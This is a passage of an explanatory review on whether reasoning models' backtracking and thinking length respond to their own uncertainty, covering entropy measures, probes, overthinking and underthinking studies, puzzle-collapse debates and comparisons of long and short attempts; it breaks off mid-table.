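# Whether reasoning models' backtracking and thinking length respond to their own uncertainty

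## Reasoning traces and the meanings of uncertainty

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Given a competition math problem, it may write thousands of words of trial calculation and then a short reply. Models backtrack frequently in these traces. A model may state an answer, write "wait", recheck the calculation and often reach the same answer again. A person who wrote like that would probably be unsure of the answer, but whether this is also true of a model has to be tested. Backtracking and trace length might depend on how uncertain the model is, or they might be habits from training that stay much the same however the calculation is going.

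The question matters to people who pay for a model's output, because reasoning that continues after the answer has stopped changing adds time and expense. It also matters to people who read a trace to judge how far to trust the answer. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, working on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answer. It is much less clear how far this evidence applies to closed commercial models, or to work such as writing and long software projects.

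### How a trace comes about

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Thinking length is the number of tokens in the reasoning trace.

A trace ends by the same mechanism. The vocabulary contains a special end-of-thinking token, which has some probability, usually tiny, at every step. When the software draws it, the trace ends and the model writes its answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also force the trace to end. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba, describes one way to do this. Once the thinking reaches a length set by the user, the software inserts a statement that time is short, and the model answers from what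 it has worked out so far.

Training produces this format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first reasoning models, describes an early version trained purely by reinforcement learning, a procedure that makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was placed between the right markers. It did not score the reasoning itself, so it did not specify when the model should doubt. Training could still have reinforced doubt at useful moments, because that would lead to more correct answers. It could also have reinforced constant doubt, if the extra checks caught enough errors.

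To process a token, the model passes a vector, a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers that each add an update. The hidden state is that vector at a given layer and token. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, that the last step turns the final hidden state into next-token probabilities and drops some information. A hidden state can therefore carry information that is missing from the probabilities.

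Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. An invented trace, far shorter than a real one, might run:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. So the answer is 53. Wait, 15 and 30 are multiples of both, so I have counted them twice. There are 6 multiples of 15 up to 100, and 53 minus 6 is 47. So the answer is 47. But let me check the method on a smaller case. Up to 15 it gives 5 plus 3 minus 1, which is 7, and the list 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 has seven members. Good. The answer is 47.

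"So the answer is 53" is an answer proposal, a sentence that states a candidate answer at which the model could stop. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) counts a sentence as an answer proposal only if it contains an answer and a reader at that point could plausibly expect the reasoning to end within the next couple of sentences. "Maybe the answer is 53" would not count because it is a hedged guess. "Wait" then begins a backtrack, in which the model questions, rechecks or abandons something earlier in the trace. The end-of-thinking token comes after the last sentence, and the model has then committed to 47.

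Another backtrack in the trace begins with "But let me check" and leaves the answer unchanged. It looks much like the one that corrects an error, but it rechecks a result that was already right.

Researchers use words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" as backtracking markers because a program can count them. However, a count would include a "but" that merely joins two clauses and miss a recheck that opens with "let me verify". Studies define backtracking differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Cheng and colleagues check whether a backtracking word comes directly after an answer proposal. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to label backtracks, sudden realizations and reconsiderations in the trace.

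### What a model can be uncertain about

Liang and colleagues treat uncertainty and confidence as separate properties, although the two are opposites in everyday speech. They define uncertainty as how spread out the model's predictions are, which can be measured without knowing the right answer. Confidence is the model's belief that its prediction is correct, and it can be misplaced. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has low uncertainty and unjustified confidence.

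The usual measure of spread is entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. The term −log₂ p is the surprise of an outcome: 1 bit for something with probability one half, about 3.32 bits for something with probability one tenth. Entropy is the average surprise. When a model puts 90 per cent on one answer and 10 per cent on another, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. An even split between two answers gives exactly 1 bit, an even split among four gives 2, and complete certainty gives 0.

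Token entropy applies this formula to the probabilities for the next token. It takes little extra compute, since the model calculates those probabilities anyway. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, stress that entropy is a property of the distribution at a position in the text, not of the token sampled there. The same "wait" can be nearly certain at one position and one of several similarly likely tokens at another. Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before a token is sampled, so entropies measured at different temperatures are not directly comparable.

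Answer uncertainty applies the formula to final answers, given the trace so far. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, using "trace uncertainty" for uncertainty about the next token and "answer uncertainty" for uncertainty about the model's eventual answer. The next token can be uncertain even when the answer is already determined. Suppose that after "So the answer is 47" the model gives probability one half each to "wait" and "so", and that every continuation from either word ends in 47. Token entropy at that position is then 1 bit, and answer uncertainty is 0.

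"Wait" is among the frequent tokens with the highest average entropy in the traces that Wang, Yu and colleagues examined. Such entropy should be interpreted cautiously because, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, token probabilities mix doubt about meaning with doubt about phrasing. Some researchers try to filter out doubt about phrasing. *ARES* (2025), a method for training models to adjust their effort, averages entropy over a window of consecutive tokens, on the grounds that real indecision lasts longer than uncertainty about a comma. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds no consensus on what token entropy in a trace captures.

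Conversely, an answer's tokens can have low entropy even though the answer depended on a single earlier token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the British head of state. If the model writes that the current year is 2021, it will almost certainly answer "Queen Elizabeth", and if it writes 2024, "King Charles". The entropy of the name's tokens is low in both cases, so it doesn't show that the answer depended on the year.

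### Measuring answer uncertainty

No one can compute answer uncertainty exactly, because that would require summing over every possible continuation of the trace. Bigelow and colleagues estimate it by resampling. They cut the text at a given token, have the model finish it many times from there, and tally the final answers. They repeat this along the text, and at each position they also try other tokens that were reasonably likely. This estimates how likely each final answer was at each position, but it requires generating a very large amount of text. Free-text answers also have to be matched by meaning, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups the sampled outputs by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

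Forced answering takes less compute. Boppana and colleagues cut the trace short, prompt the model to answer immediately and read the probabilities of options A to D. In *EAT*, a method for ending reasoning early, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) append the end-of-thinking token and compute the entropy of the next token. This is a token entropy, but at that position it may serve as a proxy for answer uncertainty.

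Forced answering measures a model's uncertainty about the answer it could give if it stopped now, while resampling measures uncertainty about the answer it will reach if it continues. For example, a model may be halfway through a long multiplication that it nearly always gets right. If it is forced to answer at that point, it has to guess, and its probabilities spread over many numbers, which gives high uncertainty. If it is left to finish, it almost always reaches the same product, so resampling gives almost no uncertainty. The uncertainty at stopping seems more relevant to the decision whether to go on reasoning, since a model that is sure to reach the right product still has to do the calculation.

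### Stated confidence and probes

A simpler approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) gives the examples "61%" and "medium confidence". Cheng and colleagues obtain it inside a trace by adding an unfinished sentence after a proposed answer that calls for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They then average the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If the model puts half its probability on 8 and half on 6, the rating is 7. This rating is still generated text, so it may not match the spread of answers under resampling. It also differs from an unprompted "I'm not sure" mid-trace, which may be only a turn of phrase.

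A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from a model's hidden states rather than from its text. To train a probe for correctness, a researcher collects the hidden states at a few thousand answer proposals, labels each proposal right or wrong, and fits weights that turn a hidden state into a number between 0 and 1. Such probes predict correctness, though how well they do so varies with the model and the task. Boppana and colleagues instead train probes to predict which option the model will finally choose, and Zur, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, use them to predict the whole distribution of future answers. Because the researcher supplies the labels and a separate procedure fits the weights, a good probe score shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not whether the model uses it.

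Researchers evaluate all these scores in two ways. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case, say a correct answer, above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers it rates 0.8 are right. Liang and colleagues point out that papers often report AUROC as if it measured calibration, although AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and calibration depends on their values. A probe that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but is badly calibrated if half the answers are wrong. A probe that gives 0.6 to every answer, on a test where the model gets 60 per cent right, is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

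### Four questions

The claim that length and backtracking respond to uncertainty can mean several things, and evidence for a weak version does not establish a stronger one. In order of increasing strength:

1. Across problems, are traces longer and fuller of backtracking where the model is more uncertain?
2. Within one problem, do the more uncertain attempts run longer and backtrack more?
3. Within one trace, do the backtracks come at the moments when uncertainty is high?
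4. If an experimenter changes the uncertainty, do length and backtracking change with it?

Difficulty alone can make trace length and backtracking rise with uncertainty across problems. Suppose a model works through each problem step by step, writes "wait" after every fifth step, and stops when the steps run out. Each step has a 3 per cent chance of an error that ruins the answer. An easy problem takes 10 steps, so its trace contains 2 waits and its answer is right about 74 per cent of the time. A hard problem takes 50 steps, so its trace contains 10 waits and its answer is right about 22 per cent of the time, with wrong answers spread over many values. Length, backtracking and answer uncertainty rise together across these problems because all three depend on the number of steps, even though the model never uses its uncertainty to decide when to backtrack or stop.

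Comparing attempts at the same problem rules out this explanation, because the difficulty stays fixed. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026), which compares human and model effort, gives each problem its own baseline in the statistical analysis, so that only departures from that baseline count. The paper borrows a distinction from the psychology of metacognition between monitoring one's uncertainty and controlling one's effort. Two systems can both spend longer on hard problems and still differ in which of their attempts they prolong. Even among attempts at the same problem, a common cause can affect both trace length and uncertainty. For example, an early wrong turn gives the model more to undo, which lengthens the trace, and also leaves the answer more uncertain.

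The timing of backtracks is a stricter test of whether they respond to uncertainty, because a model that backtracks out of habit at a steady rate would do so equally often when certain and uncertain. But if training has taught a model to write "wait" after any sentence of the form "so the answer is", its backtracks will cluster at proposed answers however uncertain it is. A fair test therefore compares the model's uncertainty at the proposed answers it backtracks from with its uncertainty at those it commits to.

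Only an intervention can show that uncertainty affects what the model does. One such intervention is steering, in which the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the model's hidden states while it generates text. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) explains the reasoning for a related behaviour, declining to answer. If confidence drives this behaviour, the model should decline less often when its confidence is raised and more often when it is lowered. The corresponding prediction for reasoning traces is that a model with higher confidence will backtrack less often and commit to an answer earlier.

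*U-Space* (2026), a study of where uncertainty arises in language models, lengthens the reasoning while holding the question and answer fixed, and examines how measures of uncertainty change. This tests whether length affects measured uncertainty, rather than whether uncertainty affects length. A vector that researchers have labelled "confidence" may also carry other things, such as a brisker writing style, which could shorten a trace without changing how sure the model is. A convincing experiment therefore has to check that the answer uncertainty changed, and that other vectors of the same size do not have the same effect.

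## Thinking length and the difficulty of the problem

Reasoning models generally write longer traces on harder problems. However, their traces are much longer than the answer requires on very easy problems, and sometimes get shorter on problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve.

Researchers measure a problem's difficulty by its school grade, the number of moves in its solution, how long people take to solve it, or how often models fail to solve it. These measures can give different results. For example, a puzzle with a long solution may be easy for a model trained on many similar puzzles.

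### Extra work on easy problems

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, published the first broad study of overthinking, which means reasoning past the point where it improves the answer. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, for the sum of 2 and 3. Its first solution took 39 tokens, but it wrote 901 in total and reached the answer 13 times, by counting objects, checking with subtraction, and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

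Chen and colleagues define a solution as a stretch of the response that explicitly contains an answer. Among responses that contained a correct answer anywhere, the first solution was already correct in more than 92 per cent of cases. They summarize the waste in a measure called outcome efficiency:

outcome efficiency = (1/N) Σ σᵢ T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ

A response's efficiency is the number of tokens up to its first correct answer divided by its total number of tokens, or 0 if it never gives a correct answer. For the sum of 2 and 3, one response gave its first correct answer within 39 of its 901 tokens, an efficiency of 4.3 per cent. QwQ's efficiency averaged 42 per cent on ASDiv, a set of elementary-school word problems, and 52 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 46 per cent on ASDiv and 51 per cent on MATH500.

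This measure relies on the answer key, which the model doesn't have. It counts every token after the first correct answer as waste, including a check that would have caught an error if there had been one. Stopping at the first solution would also have lost the remaining correct responses (up to 8 per cent), which could have lowered accuracy by several points. A second measure in the study counts the tokens in solutions that use a new strategy, and by that measure 62 to 71 per cent of the tokens were useful. The second solution often just repeated the method of the first.

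Length rose with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 845 tokens on ASDiv, 1,056 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 2,704 on MATH500. But the number of solutions per problem fell between the two easiest levels of MATH500 and the two hardest, from about 4.6 to 3.9 for R1 and from 3.7 to 3.0 for QwQ. If the models were rechecking answers because they were unsure of them, one would expect more solutions on the harder problems. However, the count misses any backtracking before the model reaches an answer, and hard problems give it more opportunity to backtrack at that stage.

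Chen and colleagues compared reasoning models with separate conventional models, which also differ in other ways. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The table shows some of their results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, on arithmetic word problems and on date calculations that the researchers made progressively harder. Lengths are in words and include the final answer.

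| Problems | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Words without trace | Words with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv, grade 1 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 47 | 320 |
| ASDiv, grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

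On grade-1 problems the model wrote about seven times as much but gained less than three points of accuracy, which supports the claim that it overthinks. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that thinking is worthwhile only in a narrow middle range of difficulty, because very hard tasks exceed what the model can represent. Their date results don't fit this well, since the gain from thinking kept growing, from 20 points at level 3 to 37 at level 5, even though more than half the answers were still wrong.

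### Length in proportion to the work

Some researchers think that reasoning models lengthen their responses by the same proportion on easy and hard problems. In *Think How to Think*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the conventional model Qwen2.5-7B with a reasoning model of similar size that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces. The reasoning model's responses were around four times as long on both GSM8K and the much harder MATH-500, but the accuracy gain was 5.3 per cent on the first and 22.4 per cent on the second. Liu and colleagues take the equal increase in length as a sign that reasoning models fail to perceive difficulty.

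The same reasoning model still wrote more on harder problems, averaging 1,057 tokens on GSM8K, 2,857 on MATH-500 and 10,570 on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school competition. The constant ratio means that its traces grew in proportion to the working a conventional model writes. A fixed habit of checking, such as the "wait" after every fifth step in the earlier example, would have this effect. If the model checked more when it was unsure, and was less sure on hard problems, the ratio should rise with difficulty.

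The ratio is roughly constant in some comparisons but not in others. In Chen and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about five times as much as the conventional model Llama-3.3-70B on all three test sets, but between 3.3 and 4.6 times as much as Qwen2.5-Math-72B. In the Qwen3 results, the ratio stayed between 5.5 and 7.4 across the five grades of ASDiv, with no clear trend. On dates, it rose from 3.7 at level 1 to 8.0 at level 3 and 10.3 at level 5. The rise after level 3 is hard to interpret because the answers without a trace had stopped getting longer and were mostly wrong. The rise up to level 3 is better evidence that a model can do more than multiply the length of the basic working by a fixed factor.

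Liu and colleagues also asked the reasoning model to rate the difficulty of problems. On most tests it put fewer than 20 per cent of them in the right category, and when given three options it usually chose "medium". But its traces were much longer on the hard sets, so length may depend more on what happens during the reasoning than on any judgement made at the start. The rating test was weak, though, because the prompt ended the reasoning before the model had written any, and the model had to give a number immediately.

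Reasoning models still use many tokens on easy problems. A distilled version of R1 averaged 1,199 tokens on the easiest level of MATH-500, according to *When2Think* (2026), which, like *Think How to Think*, trains models to fit length to difficulty.

### Loops and abandoned lines of reasoning

Some of the length on hard problems is repetition. Liu and colleagues found that 59.5 per cent of their 7B reasoning model's wrong answers on MATH ended in a loop, repeating the same pattern up to the maximum length, compared with 1.9 per cent of its right answers. Loops affected about 10 per cent of all responses on MATH and 2 per cent on GSM8K. If each ran to the limit of 8,192 tokens, removing them would lower the averages to roughly 2,200 tokens on MATH and 900 on GSM8K. Traces on MATH, the harder set, would still be much longer, but the gap would be smaller than in the raw averages.

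In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe another way a long trace can go wrong, "underthinking", in which a model frequently switches between lines of reasoning without exploring the promising ones far enough. This switching can make a response very long. In their main example, QwQ-32B-Preview tried 25 lines of reasoning on one problem, wrote 7,681 tokens and ended with a guess.

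They split responses at phrases such as "alternatively" and used a language model to filter out phrases that didn't mark a real change of approach. On MATH500, the number of approaches rose with difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that the number of complete solutions fell with difficulty on the same problems. Both findings can be true because a model may try many approaches to a hard problem but finish few of them.

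To measure underthinking, Wang and colleagues look only at wrong answers and ask how early the trace contained a line of reasoning that could have led to the right one:

underthinking score = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here N is the number of wrong responses, Tᵢ is the length of response i, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first promising line. If a response has no promising line, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the response adds nothing to the score. In the example, the first line was promising and ended after 411 tokens, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.65 on the hardest level of MATH500 and 0.37 on the 2024 AIME.

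These scores depend on language models that were given the correct answer and judged whether each line was promising. Wang and colleagues report that more than 70 per cent of wrong responses contained at least one promising line. But when they tested the models on 55 lines that had led to wrong answers, the models judged about 18 per cent of them promising. If a response contains ten hopeless lines and the models err independently on each at that rate, the chance that they judge at least one promising is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86 per cent. Judging errors alone could therefore produce a figure like 70 per cent, and they would also raise the underthinking score.

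Wang and colleagues provide separate evidence from an intervention. During the first 600 tokens of each line of reasoning, they subtracted 3 from the raw scores of switching words, which the model converts into probabilities. This cuts the odds of such a word to about a twentieth, so a probability of 50 per cent drops to about 5 per cent. QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3 to 44.1 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's from 73.8 to 74.8. QwQ also gained about one point on both the hardest level of MATH500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

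This suggests that at least some of QwQ's switches came too early. QwQ's accuracy rose by almost six points when the penalty cut its switching words from 16.1 to 13.9 per response. R1's accuracy barely changed, even though the penalty cut its switching words much more, from 13.8 to 5.7. Most of R1's switches may have made no difference to the answer, or the useful and harmful ones may have offset each other. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each problem, but the AIME has only 30 problems. They also didn't measure uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models switched because they were unsure.

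### Questions at the edge of a model's ability

If a model writes long traces on hard problems and always fails them, the length might reflect the difficulty or just accompany the failure. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by comparing two small models, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 (R1-Distill). They sampled ten responses per question from each model. They classed a question as easy for a model if all ten of its responses were right and hard if all ten were wrong.

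They then compared questions that both models found easy with each model's "advantage set", the questions that only that model found easy. A model answers correctly every time in both groups, but the advantage set is presumably harder, since the other model sometimes fails there. They made the same kind of comparison for hard questions. The average lengths on MATH, in tokens, were:

| Questions | DeepScaleR | R1-Distill |
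|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 1,691 | 2,323 |
| Easy only for DeepScaleR | 2,833 | 4,012 |
| Easy only for R1-Distill | 2,962 | 3,126 |
| Hard only for DeepScaleR | 5,240 | 5,412 |
| Hard only for R1-Distill | 6,646 | 7,387 |
| Hard for both | 5,846 | 6,500 |

Length increased with difficulty on easy questions, even where the model's accuracy was perfect. DeepScaleR wrote 68 per cent more on the questions only it found easy than on those both models found easy. R1-Distill showed the same pattern on MATH but not on GSM8K, where it wrote slightly less on the questions only it found easy.

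Among the hard questions, those that neither model could answer should be the hardest, but both models wrote more on those that only R1-Distill failed. Su and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably recognize extra difficulty once a question is beyond them. The evidence for this is weaker than for the easy questions, because the study capped responses at about 8,000 tokens. A trace that hits the cap has usually not reached an answer, so a question could count as hard because the model ran out of tokens. The cap also hides how much longer the longest traces would have been. An average of 7,387 tokens is close to the cap, so many of those traces had probably hit it.

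### Puzzles beyond the point of failure

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found a clearer decline. They used puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be left together.

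Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a distilled version of R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing size. As the puzzles grew, thinking length first increased while accuracy fell. Near the size at which accuracy reached zero, thinking length began to fall too, although the models had used much less than their token allowance. The fall was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude. The researchers interpret this decline as a limit on how reasoning effort scales with difficulty.

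Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the tests counted declining to write out a very long answer as failing to solve the puzzle. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to keep the list of moves from getting too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. Some of the river puzzles also had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people.

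Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and dropped the largest Hanoi puzzles and the river puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept the main finding, since the models failed at sizes well within the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a ten-disk solution needs roughly 10,000 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. The first illegal move also came early, around the 40th of 255 moves with eight disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, but suggests that models misjudge how many tokens they have left and cut their answers short.

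Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Towers of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single reply had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Tokens per request rose with the number of disks as long as the model could solve the puzzle, then fell. The length of the required reply therefore can't fully explain the failures or the drop in tokens. When two copies of the model worked together, token use stayed high even as they failed, and they often moved the same disks back and forth indefinitely.

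On solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat, without especially long reasoning. It used the most tokens on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves are legal. The length of its reasoning therefore tracked how constrained the puzzle was rather than its size.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the shorter traces reflect an implicit recognition that the task is infeasible. If so, low confidence would shorten reasoning on these puzzles, whereas uncertain models are usually expected to think longer. But none of these studies measured answer uncertainty, and a model might also stop early because training has made long, repetitive lists unlikely. The points of failure are for models from 2025 and don't show where current models would fail.

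### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

A model's training may determine which problems it produces long traces for. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. They suspect that examples of larger river-crossing puzzles are scarce on the web.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (*Performative Thinking?*, 2025) tested the role of familiarity under controlled conditions. They trained a small network, similar to a language model, from scratch on 500,000 mazes and the steps that A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, takes to solve each one. The number of A* steps is an exact measure of difficulty, and a network that had learned the algorithm would write out as many steps as A* takes.

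On new mazes from the generator used for its training data, the network found a valid path 80 per cent of the time, and its trace length roughly followed the number of A* steps. On mazes from a different generator, trace length no longer followed the number of steps. The network solved only 5 of 100 empty grids, which have no walls and should be trivial, and some traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how much computation it needs.

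This is strong evidence about their network but limited evidence about large reasoning models. The network had no general language training or reinforcement learning. On the empty grids, it mostly no longer carried out the algorithm correctly, so those traces show how it breaks down rather than how it allocates effort. Still, the experiment shows that a correlation between length and difficulty on familiar problems need not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Much of the evidence above comes from school and competition mathematics, which is very familiar material for large reasoning models.

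### Measurements from 2026

Token use still generally increases with difficulty. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive abilities, finds that it grows roughly exponentially with a problem's difficulty score for essentially every model tested. The count includes the problem's own tokens, so longer questions may account for some of the growth.

The relationship is much weaker on visual puzzles. Wang compared human and model effort by checking whether the puzzles that took people longest also produced the longest traces from five open-weight reasoning models. The rank correlations were between 0.16 and 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Human solving time may be a poor guide to what is hard for a model, so this doesn't show that the models failed to detect the difficulty.

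Current models also differ in how much they adjust their thinking length to difficulty. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and compared thinking length on the hardest and easiest quarters of the tasks. Stronger models thought considerably longer on the hard tasks, while weaker models thought almost equally long on both. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, used only 319 thinking tokens per attempt, whereas Kimi K3 used 24,015 and succeeded 32 per cent of the time. Some 2026 models therefore still overthink easy tasks, but not all reasoning models do.

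The evidence on thinking length for the hardest problems is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what other people believe, finds that errors cluster among extremely long responses, especially on its most complex benchmark. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts problems into four levels of difficulty and finds that failed attempts are shorter at the hardest level than at the easiest. Their average length fell from 101,700 tokens to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 79,100 to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Correct solutions are rare at all but the easiest level. Changes of strategy became more frequent per 1,000 tokens, which the paper interprets as models abandoning each path sooner on harder problems.

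Looking only at failed attempts exaggerates this decline. At the easiest level, successful attempts were shorter, so excluding them raises the average. At the hardest level, there were almost no successes to exclude. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average fell by 13 per cent across all attempts, compared with 31 per cent among failed attempts alone, and Gemini's fell by 26 per cent compared with 36. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 showed no steady decline, and Kimi used the most tokens at the hardest level.

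## Thinking length and the model's uncertainty about one question

When a reasoning model attempts the same question many times, so that difficulty stays fixed, its longer attempts are wrong more often than its shorter ones. But a model can be wrong without being uncertain, and most studies compare thinking length with correctness rather than with a measure of uncertainty.

### Short and long attempts at the same question

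*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) sampled 20 responses per question from four open-weight reasoning models, using 90 problems from three mathematics competitions and 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. For each question, it compared the responses with the shortest and longest traces and a random response. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

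| Model | Math: shortest | Math: random | Math: longest | Science: shortest | Science: random | Science: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

The longest traces did 12 to 19 points worse than random ones on the math problems. The shortest traces did better than random ones by a smaller margin, between 2 and 5 points for three of the models. Each of those figures comes from one attempt at each of 90 problems, so its standard error could be as high as 5 points. The results are therefore better evidence that unusually long attempts go wrong than that the shortest attempt is best. Hassid and colleagues left out traces that hit the limit of 32,768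 tokens, so endless loops don't explain the pattern.

They also sorted the questions into thirds by how often each model answered them correctly. The average thinking lengths on the math problems, in thousands of tokens, were:

| Model | Easy: right | Easy: wrong | Medium: right | Medium: wrong | Hard: right | Hard: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 5.3 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 12.4 | 16.8 |
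| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.9 | 13.7 | 10.9 | 17.3 | 14.4 | 15.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.4 | none | 14.8 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 13.0 | none | 15.3 | 20.9 | 23.0 | 31.7 |

Harder questions had longer traces, as in the studies that compare problems, and within each third the wrong attempts were longer than the right ones. But this second table doesn't hold the question fixed. The harder questions in each third account for more of the wrong attempts, so part of the difference within a third still comes from difficulty. The comparison of shortest and longest traces doesn't have this problem.

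On the hardest third of the science questions, the difference disappeared. Right answers took slightly more tokens than wrong ones for three models and the same number for DeepSeek-R1-0528. This may be because the models were guessing. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and it is just as uncertain when it guesses right as when it guesses wrong. If thinking length varies with uncertainty rather than with error, right and wrong guesses should take the same number of tokens.

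Wang also compared attempts at the same item, but used only one attempt from each of several models. On a test of intuitive reasoning, successful traces were about 28 per cent shorter than failed ones on the same item, and they were also shorter on visual puzzles. On a test of relational reasoning, the direction of the difference depended on the statistical model, and each reasoning model made only five to eight errors. On the visual puzzles, people instead took about 27 per cent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, perhaps because some gave up early. Wang's evidence on models is weaker than that of Hassid and colleagues, because an item that is easy for one model may be hard for another, so comparing models on the same item doesn't fully control for difficulty.

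Longer attempts could also fail more often even if uncertainty had no effect on their length. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with its 3 per cent chance of a ruinous error at each step, can solve a question by a 10-step method or a 20-step one, and picks between them at random. It will be right about 74 per cent of the time with the short method and 54 per cent with the long one.

### How much of the link comes from difficulty

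Many studies pool right and wrong attempts at different questions, which makes the link between length and error look much stronger than it is for any one question. Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each, with these invented results:

| Question | Right attempts | Average tokens when right | Wrong attempts | Average tokens when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
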